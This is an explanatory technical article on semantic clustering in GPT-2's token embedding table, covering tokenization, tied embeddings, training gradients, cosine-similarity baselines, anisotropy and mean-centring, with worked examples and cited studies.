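# Semantic Clustering of Token Embeddings in GPT-2-Style Language Models, and How to Test for It with Cosine Similarity

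## Token embeddings, categories and cosine similarity

A token embedding is the list of numbers that a language model stores for one token in its vocabulary. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a number or a symbol. The list is a vector, with a length and a direction, in a space of several hundred dimensions. Its numbers start out random and change as the model learns to predict text. Words with related meanings often end up with vectors that point in similar directions, even though training doesn't label which words are animals and which are months. To check this for a particular semantic category, such as months or first names, researchers usually compare the vectors' directions using cosine similarity. They also need to consider what else could make two vectors point in similar directions.

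GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient for such a check because anyone can download it and read its vectors. It is tiny by 2026 standards. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All four learned from 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

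A "GPT-2-style" model is a decoder-only transformer that learns to predict the next token. A transformer is a stack of layers in which the vector at each position takes in information from other positions. "Decoder-only" means, in practice, that this information comes only from earlier tokens. RoBERTa, which is often used in embedding research, does not have this restriction and learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Its embedding table has almost the same shape as GPT-2's, but results from one model may not hold for the other.

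### How GPT-2 cuts text into tokens

GPT-2 splits text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe. The procedure splits a large body of text into words and starts with single characters as the vocabulary. It then repeatedly counts every pair of neighbouring tokens and joins the most frequent pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. For example, if "t" and "h" are the most common neighbours, "th" becomes a token, and a later round may join "th" and "e". Because frequent pairs are joined first, common words become single tokens while rare words remain split into several.

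GPT-2's version starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so it can represent any string. Radford and colleagues found that merging by frequency alone wasted places in the vocabulary on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They therefore blocked merges between different types of character, such as letters and punctuation, but made an exception for spaces. As a result, many of GPT-2's word tokens begin with a space. In "The dog eats", the second token is " dog", including the space. "dog" without a space before it, as at the start of a text or after an opening bracket, is a different token, and "Dog" is another.

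Each token has a number. The software developer Simon Willison gives 3290 for " dog", 464 for "The" and 262 for " the". In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" is 15496 and " Hello" is 18435. These numbers only identify the tokens. They don't indicate that "The" and " the" are the same word, so any similarity between the two tokens' vectors has to come from training.

Some words and numbers have no token of their own. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written version of a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows that "Tokenization" splits into two tokens. The number 127 is one token but 677 is two, so GPT-2 stores no single vector for 677 to compare with other tokens' vectors.

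### The embedding table

GPT-2 small, the 117-million-parameter version, stores its token embeddings in a table with 50,257 rows, one for each token, and 768 columns. The table holds about 38.6 million numbers, roughly a third of the model's parameters. The larger versions have the same number of rows but 1,024, 1,280 or 1,600 columns.

Suppose the text so far is "The dog". The program replaces " dog" with its number, 3290, and fetches that row of the table. It then adds a vector of the same width that represents the token's position in the text. A separate table holds 1,024 of these position vectors, because GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time. The sum goes into the first of twelve layers. Each layer changes the vector, and the last one again outputs 768 numbers, which the model uses to make a prediction.

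For this GPT-2 uses the embedding table a second time. It multiplies the final vector, number by number, with each of the 50,257 rows and adds up the products, so that every token in the vocabulary gets a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, had set out this scheme in three lines for the first GPT, and GPT-2 kept it:

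h₀ = U Wₑ + Wₚ

hₗ = transformer_block(hₗ₋₁), for each layer l from 1 to n

P(u) = softmax(hₙ Wₑᵀ)

Wₑ is the table of token embeddings and Wₚ is the table of position vectors. U selects the rows for the tokens in the text, and the superscript T means the table is transposed. The same Wₑ appears in the first and last lines. In a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 code on DagsHub, a site for sharing machine-learning projects, a single variable, wte, is likewise used both to look up the input rows and to compute the output scores. Because the input and output share this table, training shapes a token's vector through both the words that follow the token and the contexts that precede it.

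### Token embeddings and contextual representations

After training, the row for a token is the same in every text, but the vector that passes through the layers changes with the surrounding text. The token " bank", for example, has a single row for both riversides and financial institutions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of someone who walks along a pond and notices trees along the bank. The layers can combine the vector for "bank" with information from "pond", and the result fits a riverside. A vector changed in this way is called a contextual representation.

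In a GPT-2-style model, only earlier words can have this effect. In another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a chicken didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired or too wide. "Tired" would show that "it" means the chicken, and "wide" that it means the road, but both words come after "it", so the vector at "it" may carry information about both the chicken and the road.

Luisto (2025) points out in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* that token embeddings depend neither on neighbouring tokens nor on position, so a researcher can study them directly from the embedding table. Studying contextual representations requires sample texts, and the choice of texts considerably affects the results. Token embeddings avoid that problem, but a word with several senses gets one vector for all of them. For example, " orange" has the same vector whether it means the fruit or the colour.

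Researchers use different names for these vectors. Luisto calls them "input embeddings", while Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, call them "static embeddings". Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, call them "base embeddings" and keep "static" for older systems such as word2vec and GloVe, which train word vectors separately rather than as part of a transformer.

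### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors agree in direction. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of a and b divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is found by multiplying the two vectors' numbers at each position and adding the results. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

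If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. If b is made ten times as long, (40, 30), the dot product rises to 240 and the length of b rises to 50, so the cosine is 240/(5×50), which is still 0.96. Scaling a vector by any positive factor leaves the cosine unchanged because the factor multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

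Jurafsky and Martin use word counts to illustrate the value of cosine similarity. They describe a word by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia. The vector for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2), for "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325). The vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital", yet their cosine is 0.996 because their counts have similar proportions. The cosine of "information" and "cherry" is 0.018. A raw dot product would favour frequent words because they have larger counts.

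GPT-2's embeddings are vectors of learned numbers, some of them negative, and their lengths vary less than those of count vectors. Luisto found an average length of 3.96 in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Length would therefore distort a dot product less here, and cosine similarity removes its effect entirely. A cosine score still has to be compared with a baseline. Two randomly chosen GPT-2 small tokens already average about 0.27, so a score of 0.4 for " dog" and " cat" would mean little if compared only with zero.

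### Categories and clusters

A semantic category is a set of tokens that people group together because they refer to the same kind of thing. A cluster is a set of tokens whose vectors lie close together for any reason, so it may not match a semantic category. For a fair test, the researcher lists the tokens in each category before looking at any vectors.

Grindrod and Grindrod divided RoBERTa's 50,265 token embeddings into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around a chosen number of centres. One cluster contains " both", "Both", " Both", " between" and " combination", which hardly form a category. First names do form a category, but they are spread over at least two clusters, one containing " Michael" and " John" with a leading space and another containing "Michael" and "John" without it.

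Members of a category need not be very similar in meaning either. Jurafsky and Martin report that muscle and bone, both parts of the body, got only 3.65 in SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 10. It therefore makes sense to judge a category by the average over all its pairs rather than expect every pair to score high.

### Four reasons for two tokens to be close

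Two tokens may have close embeddings because they name the same kind of thing, as " dog" and " cat" do, or because they share a topic, like " dog" and " leash". Jurafsky and Martin call the first relation "similarity" and the second "relatedness". Coffee and a cup, for example, are related because they are part of the same everyday event, though they have practically no features in common. Grindrod and Grindrod found clusters of both kinds in RoBERTa's embeddings: one of body parts, including " legs", " knee" and " neck", and one of medical words, including " medication", " pharmaceutical" and " bacteria".

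Whether a word's nearest neighbours share its kind or its topic depends partly on how many surrounding words the model uses in training. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment by Levy and Goldberg with word2vec, which learns a word's vector from the words around it. With two words of context on each side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and other words from the Harry Potter books. GPT-2 predicts only the next token but can draw on hundreds of earlier ones, so we can't tell from its design alone whether kind or topic will count for more.

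Tokens can also be alike in grammar. " running" and " eating" are different activities, but they fit the same slots in a sentence, for instance after "she was". Some of RoBERTa's clusters contain only words in "-ing", others only words in "-ed" or only adjectives. Tokens can also be different spellings of the same word, such as " dog" and "Dog". A cluster that Grindrod and Grindrod label "God and deities" includes " God", "God" and " god" among its most central members. When Khatir and colleagues split embedding tables into smaller and smaller groups, the groups followed word forms more strongly.

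All four reasons can apply to a single pair of tokens. " dog" and " cat" both name animals, occur in writing about pets, are singular nouns, and consist of a space and three lower-case letters. Any of the four explanations would predict a high cosine between them.

### The question to test

The test is whether the tokens of a category are closer to one another than to comparable tokens outside it. The result depends largely on the choice of outside tokens, which should resemble the category's members in grammar and written form, and in topic as far as possible, so that the main remaining difference is the kind of thing they refer to.

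The within-category similarity is the average cosine over all pairs in the category. A category of n tokens has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the twelve months form 66. The baseline is the average cosine over comparison pairs that do not share the category, and the similarity gap is the within-category similarity minus the baseline. For example, if animal tokens average 0.45 and comparison pairs of other singular, lower-case nouns average 0.40, the gap is 0.05. If the comparison pairs came from the entire vocabulary, including punctuation marks and word fragments, the gap would probably look larger, and part of it would have nothing to do with animals.

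## How training brings similar tokens together

Training adjusts token embeddings so that the model predicts the next token better. Tokens that occur in similar places, such as " June" and " October", get similar adjustments, even though training never compares their embeddings with each other. In GPT-2, these adjustments reach each embedding by two routes, because the model uses the same table (the tied embeddings) to supply the input vectors and to score the next token.

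### The pull on a possible next token

Let h be the model's final vector at one position in a text, and eⱼ the embedding of token j. Token j's score is then h · eⱼ, and softmax gives it the probability

P(j) = exp(h · eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(h · eₖ)

Suppose token y comes next in the text. Training tries to reduce the loss, −log P(y), which is small when the model gave y a high probability. Written out, the loss is

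−h · e_y + log Σₖ exp(h · eₖ)

If the score of token j rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate P(j). The first term falls at the rate 1 if j is the token that came next, and otherwise doesn't change. Because the score is h · eⱼ, the chain rule multiplies the result by h:

gradient on eⱼ = (P(j) − 1) h if j came next, and P(j) h if it did not

Training moves each embedding a small step against its gradient. When token j comes next, its embedding moves in the direction of h, and the step is larger the less the model expected j. When another token comes next, eⱼ moves away from h in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave it. Over all positions t in the text, the total pull on eⱼ is

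Σₜ (1[yₜ = j] − Pₜ(j)) hₜ

where 1[yₜ = j] is 1 if token j came next at position t and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the phrase "born in ___" occurs 100 times and produces the same vector h each time. " June" follows it 6 times, " October" 5 times and " dog" never. Early in training, the model gives every token a probability of about 1/50,257, or 0.00002, which adds up to 0.002 over the 100 positions. The pull on " June" is therefore 5.998h, on " October" 4.998h and on " dog" −0.002h. The two months move in the same direction by slightly different amounts, while " dog" hardly moves. If " dog" often follows "walked the", it moves in the direction of that phrase's vector instead.

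The pull weakens as the model's predictions improve. Once the model gives " June" a probability of 0.06 after "born in", the sum is 6 − 100 × 0.06 = 0. Early in training, the small pushes away from contexts that a token doesn't follow are almost the same for all tokens, and they affect the baseline.

The phrase "born in" can't separate the months from all other tokens, because " London" can follow it too. Other phrases distinguish " London" from " June": " June" rarely follows "lives in", and " London" doesn't follow "in early". Two tokens end up with similar embeddings only if training moves their embeddings in similar directions across many contexts.

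Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, proved an exact version of this for a model that predicts perfectly. If two words have equal probabilities in every context, their scores must also be equal, so h · (e_u − e_v) = 0 for every final vector h. If these vectors span the space, then e_u = e_v. Their example is "the glass of water is half ___", where "empty" and "full" fit equally well. Real words are never perfectly interchangeable, and even a constant ratio between their probabilities makes their embeddings differ. If " June" were always 1.2 times as likely as " October", their scores would have to differ by log 1.2, about 0.18, in every context.

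### The pull on an input token

An embedding also affects the prediction when its token is part of the text. Each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to the vector it receives, so part of the embedding of " June" reaches the final vector directly. In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) derived that the training update through this direct route moves the token's input vector toward the output vector of the token that came next, and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model predicted.

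Numbers and commas often follow " June" and " October", so training moves the vectors of both months toward those of numbers and commas. Tokens therefore become more similar on the input side if similar text follows them, and on the output side if similar text precedes them.

Tokens that follow similar words usually also come before similar words, but not always. For example, " a" and " an" follow much the same words, so the output side of training pulls them together, but hardly any word can follow both, so the input side pulls them apart. In a model with separate input and output tables, they could be close in one table and distant in the other. A tied table has only one row for each token, so both pulls act on that row. Yao and Xu point out that every token except the last in a sequence serves once as an input and once as the token to predict. In their approximation, the two pulls add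 up.

Bertolotti and Cazzola used a small artificial language to test what happens when training pulls two tokens' input vectors together but not their output vectors. A model had to predict the hidden digit in a string of seven binary digits, given a symbol for the string's parity. Each digit had two interchangeable spellings. The two spellings of 1 were equally common, but one spelling of 0 was nine times as common as the other. With separate input and output embedding tables, the input vectors for the two spellings of each digit moved together, but only the spellings of 1 got matching output vectors. With a single shared table, the vectors for the spellings of 1 converged faster, but the distance between those for 0 fluctuated and the model was slightly less accurate.

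This experiment is better evidence for the input side than the paper's theorem is. The theorem shows only that the distance between two equivalent input vectors is at most twice the vectors' size, which is true of any two vectors.

### Which side dominates a tied table

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied models with similar models that have two separate tables. The main pair was two versions of OLMo-1B, from the OLMo family of openly documented language models. The earlier version has a tied table and the later one doesn't, but they were also trained on different versions of the same dataset.

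The columns of two separately trained embedding tables don't correspond, so directly comparing a token's vectors from the two tables gives a cosine near zero. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear map from one table to the other, then averaged the cosine between each token's two vectors. They also counted how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both tables, which doesn't require a map.

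| Tied model | Untied model | Cosine with output table | Cosine with input table | Neighbours shared with output table | Neighbours shared with input table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.719 | 0.525 | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | 0.637 | 0.507 | 40.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | – | – | 71.0% | 36.6% |

In every case, the tied table resembled the output table more than the input table. To find out why, Lopardo and colleagues retrained the tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients from the input and output sides during the first 1,000 steps. About 70% of the total came from the output side.

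They then multiplied the input side's gradients by five and trained for 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens. The tied table's similarity to the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are consistent with gradient size mattering, but they are tiny, and each setting had only one training run. If the output and input sides' original shares were 70% and 30%, a fivefold increase should have made the input side's share larger, yet the tied table was still more similar to the output table. This may be partly because the untied input table had barely moved from its random starting values by that step, so it had little structure for another table to match.

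None of these three models is GPT-2. GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, is probably the most similar to it, and had the smallest difference in shared neighbours. In GPT-2, the words before a token probably shape its embedding more than the words after it, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### Comparing embeddings with word statistics

If this account is right, we should be able to predict which embeddings are similar by counting words, without looking at the model. Yao and Xu first tested this on artificial addition problems, each with a starting number and two numbers from 11 to 20 to add to it. They checked whether the embeddings of 11 to 20 would line up in numerical order.

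The problems came in three versions. In the first, the numbers differed in which answers they led to, and their embeddings quickly became ordered. In the second, the numbers differed only in which starting numbers they appeared with, and the order took longer to emerge. In the third, all ten numbers had the same statistics for both answers and starting numbers. A simple linear model gave their embeddings nearly the same direction, but a network with a nonlinear step eventually learned an order from combinations of inputs and answers.

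Yao and Xu then trained small language models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on five parts of the Pile, a large text collection: scientific papers, mathematics problems, web pages, biomedical articles and Wikipedia. For the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each part, they counted which tokens came next and which came before. They compared the cosines between input embeddings with those between next-token counts, and the cosines between output embeddings with those between previous-token counts. Embedding similarity was related to count similarity in all five parts, most closely for pairs with very similar embeddings. The counts are therefore a better guide to tight groups of tokens than to the rest of the embedding table.

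One group in the mathematics problems was "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d", which appear as denominators, usually followed by an asterisk or a closing bracket. Their embeddings were very similar. The token "/e" has the same form and would mean the same kind of thing, but it never occurred in the training text, and its embedding wasn't similar to the others. Shared spelling alone therefore didn't make the group's embeddings similar.

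For a tied table, the derived estimate adds the next-token and previous-token counts. Yao and Xu tried this on Qwen2.5-3B, a model that was already trained. They didn't have its training text, so they used their five parts of the Pile instead. The counts reproduced the main blocks of similar tokens and the numerical order of the digits 0 to 9. They caution that the estimate depends on the model's starting values and its real training data, so it may not work for other models.

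Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out which word statistics dominate the first steps of training in a simplified transformer. One of them measures interchangeability. Apart from a correction for averages, its value for tokens i and j is

P(i) P(j) Σₖ P(k came before i) P(k came before j)

The sum is large when the same tokens tend to come before both i and j. In TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, the tokens most interchangeable with "happy" included "sad", "angry" and "scared", and those most interchangeable with "they" included "she", "he" and "it". A different statistic, which counts all the earlier words in a text, not just the last one, linked "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat". Next-token training can therefore draw on two kinds of closeness, between words of the same kind and between words on the same topic.

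In a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, the learned weights stayed close to these formulas. Im and colleagues also checked Pythia-1.4B, a more realistic model with separate input and output tables, and found strong agreement early in training that later declined, beginning in the lower layers. Simple counts of neighbouring words may therefore explain how groups first form better than they explain the groups in the fully trained model.

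### Categories from shared contexts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied the end of training. They imagine a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. A cell contains 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise. After subtracting each column's average, they use singular value decomposition, a standard method, to break the table into patterns ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. They find that a model trained for long enough arranges its word vectors according to these patterns, although it never builds the table.

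In a toy dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ___", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next strongest separated mammals from other animals. According to the theory, training picks up strong patterns first. As predicted, a two-layer transformer learned to distinguish animals from plants within 20 passes through the data, and learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

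Zhao and Thrampoulidis then used two small samples of real text, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts. The groups they found were mostly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions, but the Wikipedia sample also produced a group of months. They attribute the lack of finer meaning to the small samples, and found more meaningful groups in GPT-2's embedding table. That explanation is plausible, but they judged the groups by eye, from word clouds. They also assume in their theory that each embedding has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per embedding and 50,257 tokens, so it can't keep all the patterns separate.

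### When no context occurs twice

All these explanations rely on different words following the same context. That is common for a context of two or three words, but a context of several hundred tokens almost never occurs twice, so the training text contains only one next token for it. If " June" follows one long passage and " October" follows another, the two tokens do not share a context.

The theory of neural collapse predicts the opposite of semantic groups. Researchers first observed this pattern in image classifiers. When every example has one correct label and all labels are equally common, long training makes the vectors for examples with the same label merge and puts the different labels equally far apart. Pictures of cars end up as far from pictures of trucks as from pictures of dogs. *Beyond Co-occurence* examines how a language model can still learn that "red" is more like "blue"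 than like "circle".

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied the problem with three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input consisted of a unique number, a shade and a shape. If the shade was "dark red" and the shape was "small circle", the correct answer was "red circle". There were 800 inputs and eight possible answers. Nothing in the answers indicated that "red circle" has more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

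The transformers grouped the inputs by colour and shape anyway. After 30 passes through the data, the similarities between the models' final vectors closely followed the number of attributes that the inputs shared, and for some models the correlation came close to 1. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the vectors had moved toward the equal spacing that neural collapse predicts. The largest models showed both stages most clearly. The other two languages, which had simple grammars, gave similar results, although traces of the categories remained at the end of training.

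A much simpler model, which only adds up the vectors of the input tokens and scales the sum to a fixed length, went through the same two stages. This suggests why the grouping happens. Two inputs that both contain "dark red" share part of their sum, so they start out similar even if their answers differ. The same should hold for real text. "My uncle was born in" and "The painter was born in" may each occur only once, but the model builds both final vectors largely from the same tokens. The vectors will therefore be similar and will pull the embeddings of " June" and " October" in similar directions.

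It is less clear whether the later fading matters for GPT-2. Language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, not thousands of times, and Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. They also note that the short contexts formed by the first few tokens of any text do recur, but that nobody knows how much these contribute. They measured the final vectors for whole contexts, so their results are indirect evidence about token embeddings.

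Research on months also shows that tokens can become similar without occurring together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They proved that this regularity makes word embeddings arrange the months in a circle. When they removed every sentence containing two months, the circle remained in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to a hidden variable that governs the statistics of many words at once. For months this could be the time of year, which also affects how often words like "snow" and "beach" appear nearby. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and recovers the same circle. If GPT-2's embedding table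 has this structure too, neighbouring months should have higher cosines than months half a year apart, and an average over all 66 pairs would not show this difference.

### What to expect in GPT-2's table

Gradient updates make the embeddings of tokens that can replace one another in text more similar, so groups in the embedding table should consist of such tokens. These tokens often have related meanings. For example, animals eat, sleep and have owners, so their names appear in many of the same contexts. Names of months also share many contexts with one another, as do first names.

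Training also brings together words that are interchangeable in a sentence but differ in meaning. Opposites are the clearest case, because "happy" and "sad" or "empty" and "full" fit nearly the same sentences. Words of the same grammatical form, such as past-tense verbs, should also be close, whatever they mean. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't mean that two words have similar meanings. Conversely, " die" and " death" are close in meaning but rarely fit the same place in a sentence, so their cosine similarity may be lower than that of two unrelated nouns.

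A token's written form should matter for the same reason. " dog" and "dog" occur in different contexts, so training updates their embeddings in partly different ways. This could explain why first names in RoBERTa form separate clusters with and without a leading space.

The embedding of a token with several senses reflects the sum of the training updates from all of them. " orange" follows both "a glass of" and "painted it", so its embedding should have something in common with both the fruits and the colours, but may not fit the fruits as well as " banana" does or the colours as well as " purple" does. The positions of rare tokens' embeddings are harder to predict. These tokens seldom come next in the training text, so they get few updates as the correct next token, and even those that clearly belong to a category may stay far from its common members.

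## How similar two random GPT-2 tokens are

Two directions chosen at random in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction, written as a vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's 768 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/768. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosines average 0, with a standard deviation of √(1/768), or about 0.036.

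GPT-2's token embeddings are much more similar to each other than random directions are. Luisto computed the cosine similarity for every pair of tokens in several models, including about 1.26 billion pairs for GPT-2. The first row below gives the values for random directions.

| Embedding table | Numbers per vector | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Middle half of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
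| Random directions | 768 | 0 | 0.036 | −0.024 to 0.024 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.270 | 0.054 | 0.235 to 0.302 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 0.309 | 0.047 | 0.278 to 0.337 |
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 0.023 | 0.054 | −0.014 to 0.055 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,024 | 0.324 | 0.091 | 0.273 to 0.382 |

A cosine of 0.40 is therefore about seven standard deviations above the average in RoBERTa-base but only 2.4 above it in GPT-2 small, although the two models have nearly the same vocabulary. Luisto found that the cosines roughly follow a normal distribution, which would mean that a typical GPT-2 small token has a cosine above 0.40 with nearly 400 of the other 50,256 tokens.

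The average cosine similarity between two random tokens can't be predicted from a model's design, so anyone who compares tokens this way has to measure it for the model they're using. RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large differ mainly in size, yet their averages are 0.02 and 0.32. BERT, an older model of the same kind, averages 0.14 in the version that distinguishes capital letters and 0.44 in the version that doesn't.

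Luisto did not measure GPT-2 large or XL. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) provides the closest evidence, reporting average cosines layer by layer for all four sizes of GPT-2. In large and XL, the average was low at first and grew over the first few layers. Those vectors came from running text and had position vectors added to them, so the results can't replace a measurement of the embedding table. However, they suggest that two random tokens are less similar in large and XL than in small and medium.

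### A shared part in every embedding

The high average arises because all the embeddings have something in common. Let m be the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Each embedding is then this shared mean plus a part of its own:

eᵢ = m + rᵢ

Suppose that all embeddings have the same length L and that every own part rᵢ is at right angles to m. The dot product of two embeddings is then |m|² + rᵢ · rⱼ. Dividing by L² gives the cosine:

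c = |m|²/L² + (|r|²/L²) c′

Here c′ is the cosine between the two own parts. For unrelated tokens c′ averages about 0, which leaves |m|²/L². This is the average cosine of random pairs, c₀. By Pythagoras, |r|²/L² is then 1 − c₀, so

c = c₀ + (1 − c₀) c′, and therefore c′ = (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀)

If " dog" and " cat" have a cosine of 0.40 in GPT-2 small, the parts of their embeddings that aren't common to all tokens have a cosine of (0.40 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 0.18. By the same formula, a raw cosine of 0.27 becomes 0, and one of 0.20 becomes about −0.10.

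If the formula holds, the cosine between a token and the mean should be |m|/L = √0.270 ≈ 0.519. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small's attention weights, reports a separately measured average of 0.518. Subtracting the mean from every embedding lowers the average to −0.005, so a single shared direction accounts for practically all of the 0.27.

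GPT-2 small's token embeddings are more spread out than the "narrow cone" researchers often use to describe such embeddings. A typical token's embedding has a cosine of 0.518 with the mean direction, an angle of 59 degrees, so most of the embedding is specific to that token rather than shared with others.

The formula is an approximation because token lengths in GPT-2 small vary by about 11% around their average, and some tokens lie closer to the mean direction than others. If two tokens each have a cosine of 0.6 with the mean and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If each has a cosine of 0.4 with the mean, it is 0.16. Centring the embeddings, by subtracting their mean m from each one before computing cosines, is more accurate.

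There is also a good argument that centring discards nothing the model needs. Subtracting m from every embedding lowers every next-token score, h · eⱼ, by the same amount, h · m, so softmax gives the same probabilities. On the input side, adding m to every position vector would keep the sums of token and position vectors unchanged. The altered model would make the same predictions as GPT-2, even though the average cosine between its random tokens would be near 0 instead of 0.27.

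### Why training produces a shared direction

At each position in the text, the output side of training pulls the embedding of the token that comes next toward the final vector h and pushes the other embeddings away. If the model gave " June" a probability of 0.05 and " June" came next, its embedding gets a pull of 0.95h. The pushes on the other embeddings add up to −0.95h, so the total is zero. With plain gradient descent, which applies these pulls and pushes as they are, the output side could move individual embeddings but not their average.

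Language models usually learn with a different method, Adam, and GPT-2 probably did too. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each number in the embedding table and divides each step by the square root of that average. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) found that for token embeddings, this average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam's steps for it are therefore about 100 times larger relative to the gradient. The pulls and pushes no longer cancel, so the average embedding drifts.

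Rare tokens contribute most to this drift. Early in training, the model gives every token a probability of about 1/50,257, which is far too high for a token that occurs once in ten million tokens. Training therefore pushes that token's embedding away from nearly every final vector and almost never pulls it toward one. The final vectors share a component, so thousands of rare tokens move away from it together. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) found that freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training greatly reduced the drift of all the others.

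GPT-2 small shows signs of this process. Just before scoring, it adds the same learned bias vector to every final vector. In the attention-weight study, the cosine between this bias and the mean embedding was −0.431, so the embeddings have moved partly in the opposite direction, as the explanation predicts.

To test the role of Adam, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, three times each, using either ordinary Adam or Coupled Adam. Coupled Adam uses the same running average for every token's embedding, so rare tokens no longer get larger steps. In the 125-million-parameter model with ordinary Adam, the length of the mean embedding was 67% of the average length of an embedding after 5 billion tokens of text and 82% after 20 billion. With Coupled Adam, this ratio never exceeded 3%.

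They also compared the cosines with people's ratings of how similar or related two words are. After training on 20 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.05 with ordinary Adam and 0.57 with Coupled Adam. The difference is probably smaller for GPT-2 itself, whose mean embedding is only about half as long as an average embedding. In larger models, with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, the mean was 40–45% of the average length, and ordinary Adam gave correlations of 0.52 to 0.55. The experiment compared differently trained models rather than raw and centred cosines from the same model, so it doesn't show how much of the lost agreement centring would restore.

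Adam may not be the only cause. Even with Coupled Adam, the mean drifted somewhat in the larger models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect the tied table, because the Pythia models have two separate tables and more evenly spread vectors. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) also locates the drift in the output embeddings. A tied table would then pass it to the input embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that syntax also favours an uneven arrangement. If so, a better training method would not remove all of the unevenness.

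### Frequency and spaces in GPT-2 small's table

GPT-2's weights have not changed since OpenAI released them, so earlier measurements still hold and anyone can repeat them. These measurements show that the embeddings also differ in ways that have little to do with meaning.

The strongest direction that singular value decomposition finds in GPT-2 small's embedding table is almost exactly the direction of the mean embedding. All 50,257 token embeddings have components of the same sign along it, so each contains at least some of this shared part.

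Most of the token embedding table's 768 columns average close to zero. A few have large averages and vary little from token to token. These are mostly the columns used to represent position, and the position vectors are nearly zero in the rest. The low variation between tokens leaves room to represent position, but it is unclear why the averages in these columns are large.

Column 138, counting from 0, is an exception. It has a large average, varies more than most columns and contains hardly any information about position. Its value is higher for tokens that are common in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, and for tokens early in the vocabulary, which byte-pair encoding created first because they were frequent. Column 137 has no such pattern. Many of GPT-2's layers first multiply column 138 by an unusually large factor, so the model probably uses it. The column may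 hold a first guess at each token's probability, based only on how common the token is, which the layers then adjust to the text.

Frequency also affects embedding length. Common tokens have shorter embeddings on average, and many of the longest belong to tokens that hardly ever appeared in GPT-2's training data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's results suggest that the drift causes this. In their models trained with ordinary Adam, the correlation between length and frequency was about −0.5 to −0.65. With Coupled Adam it became positive, ranging from 0.77 to 0.87 in the models of GPT-2's design.

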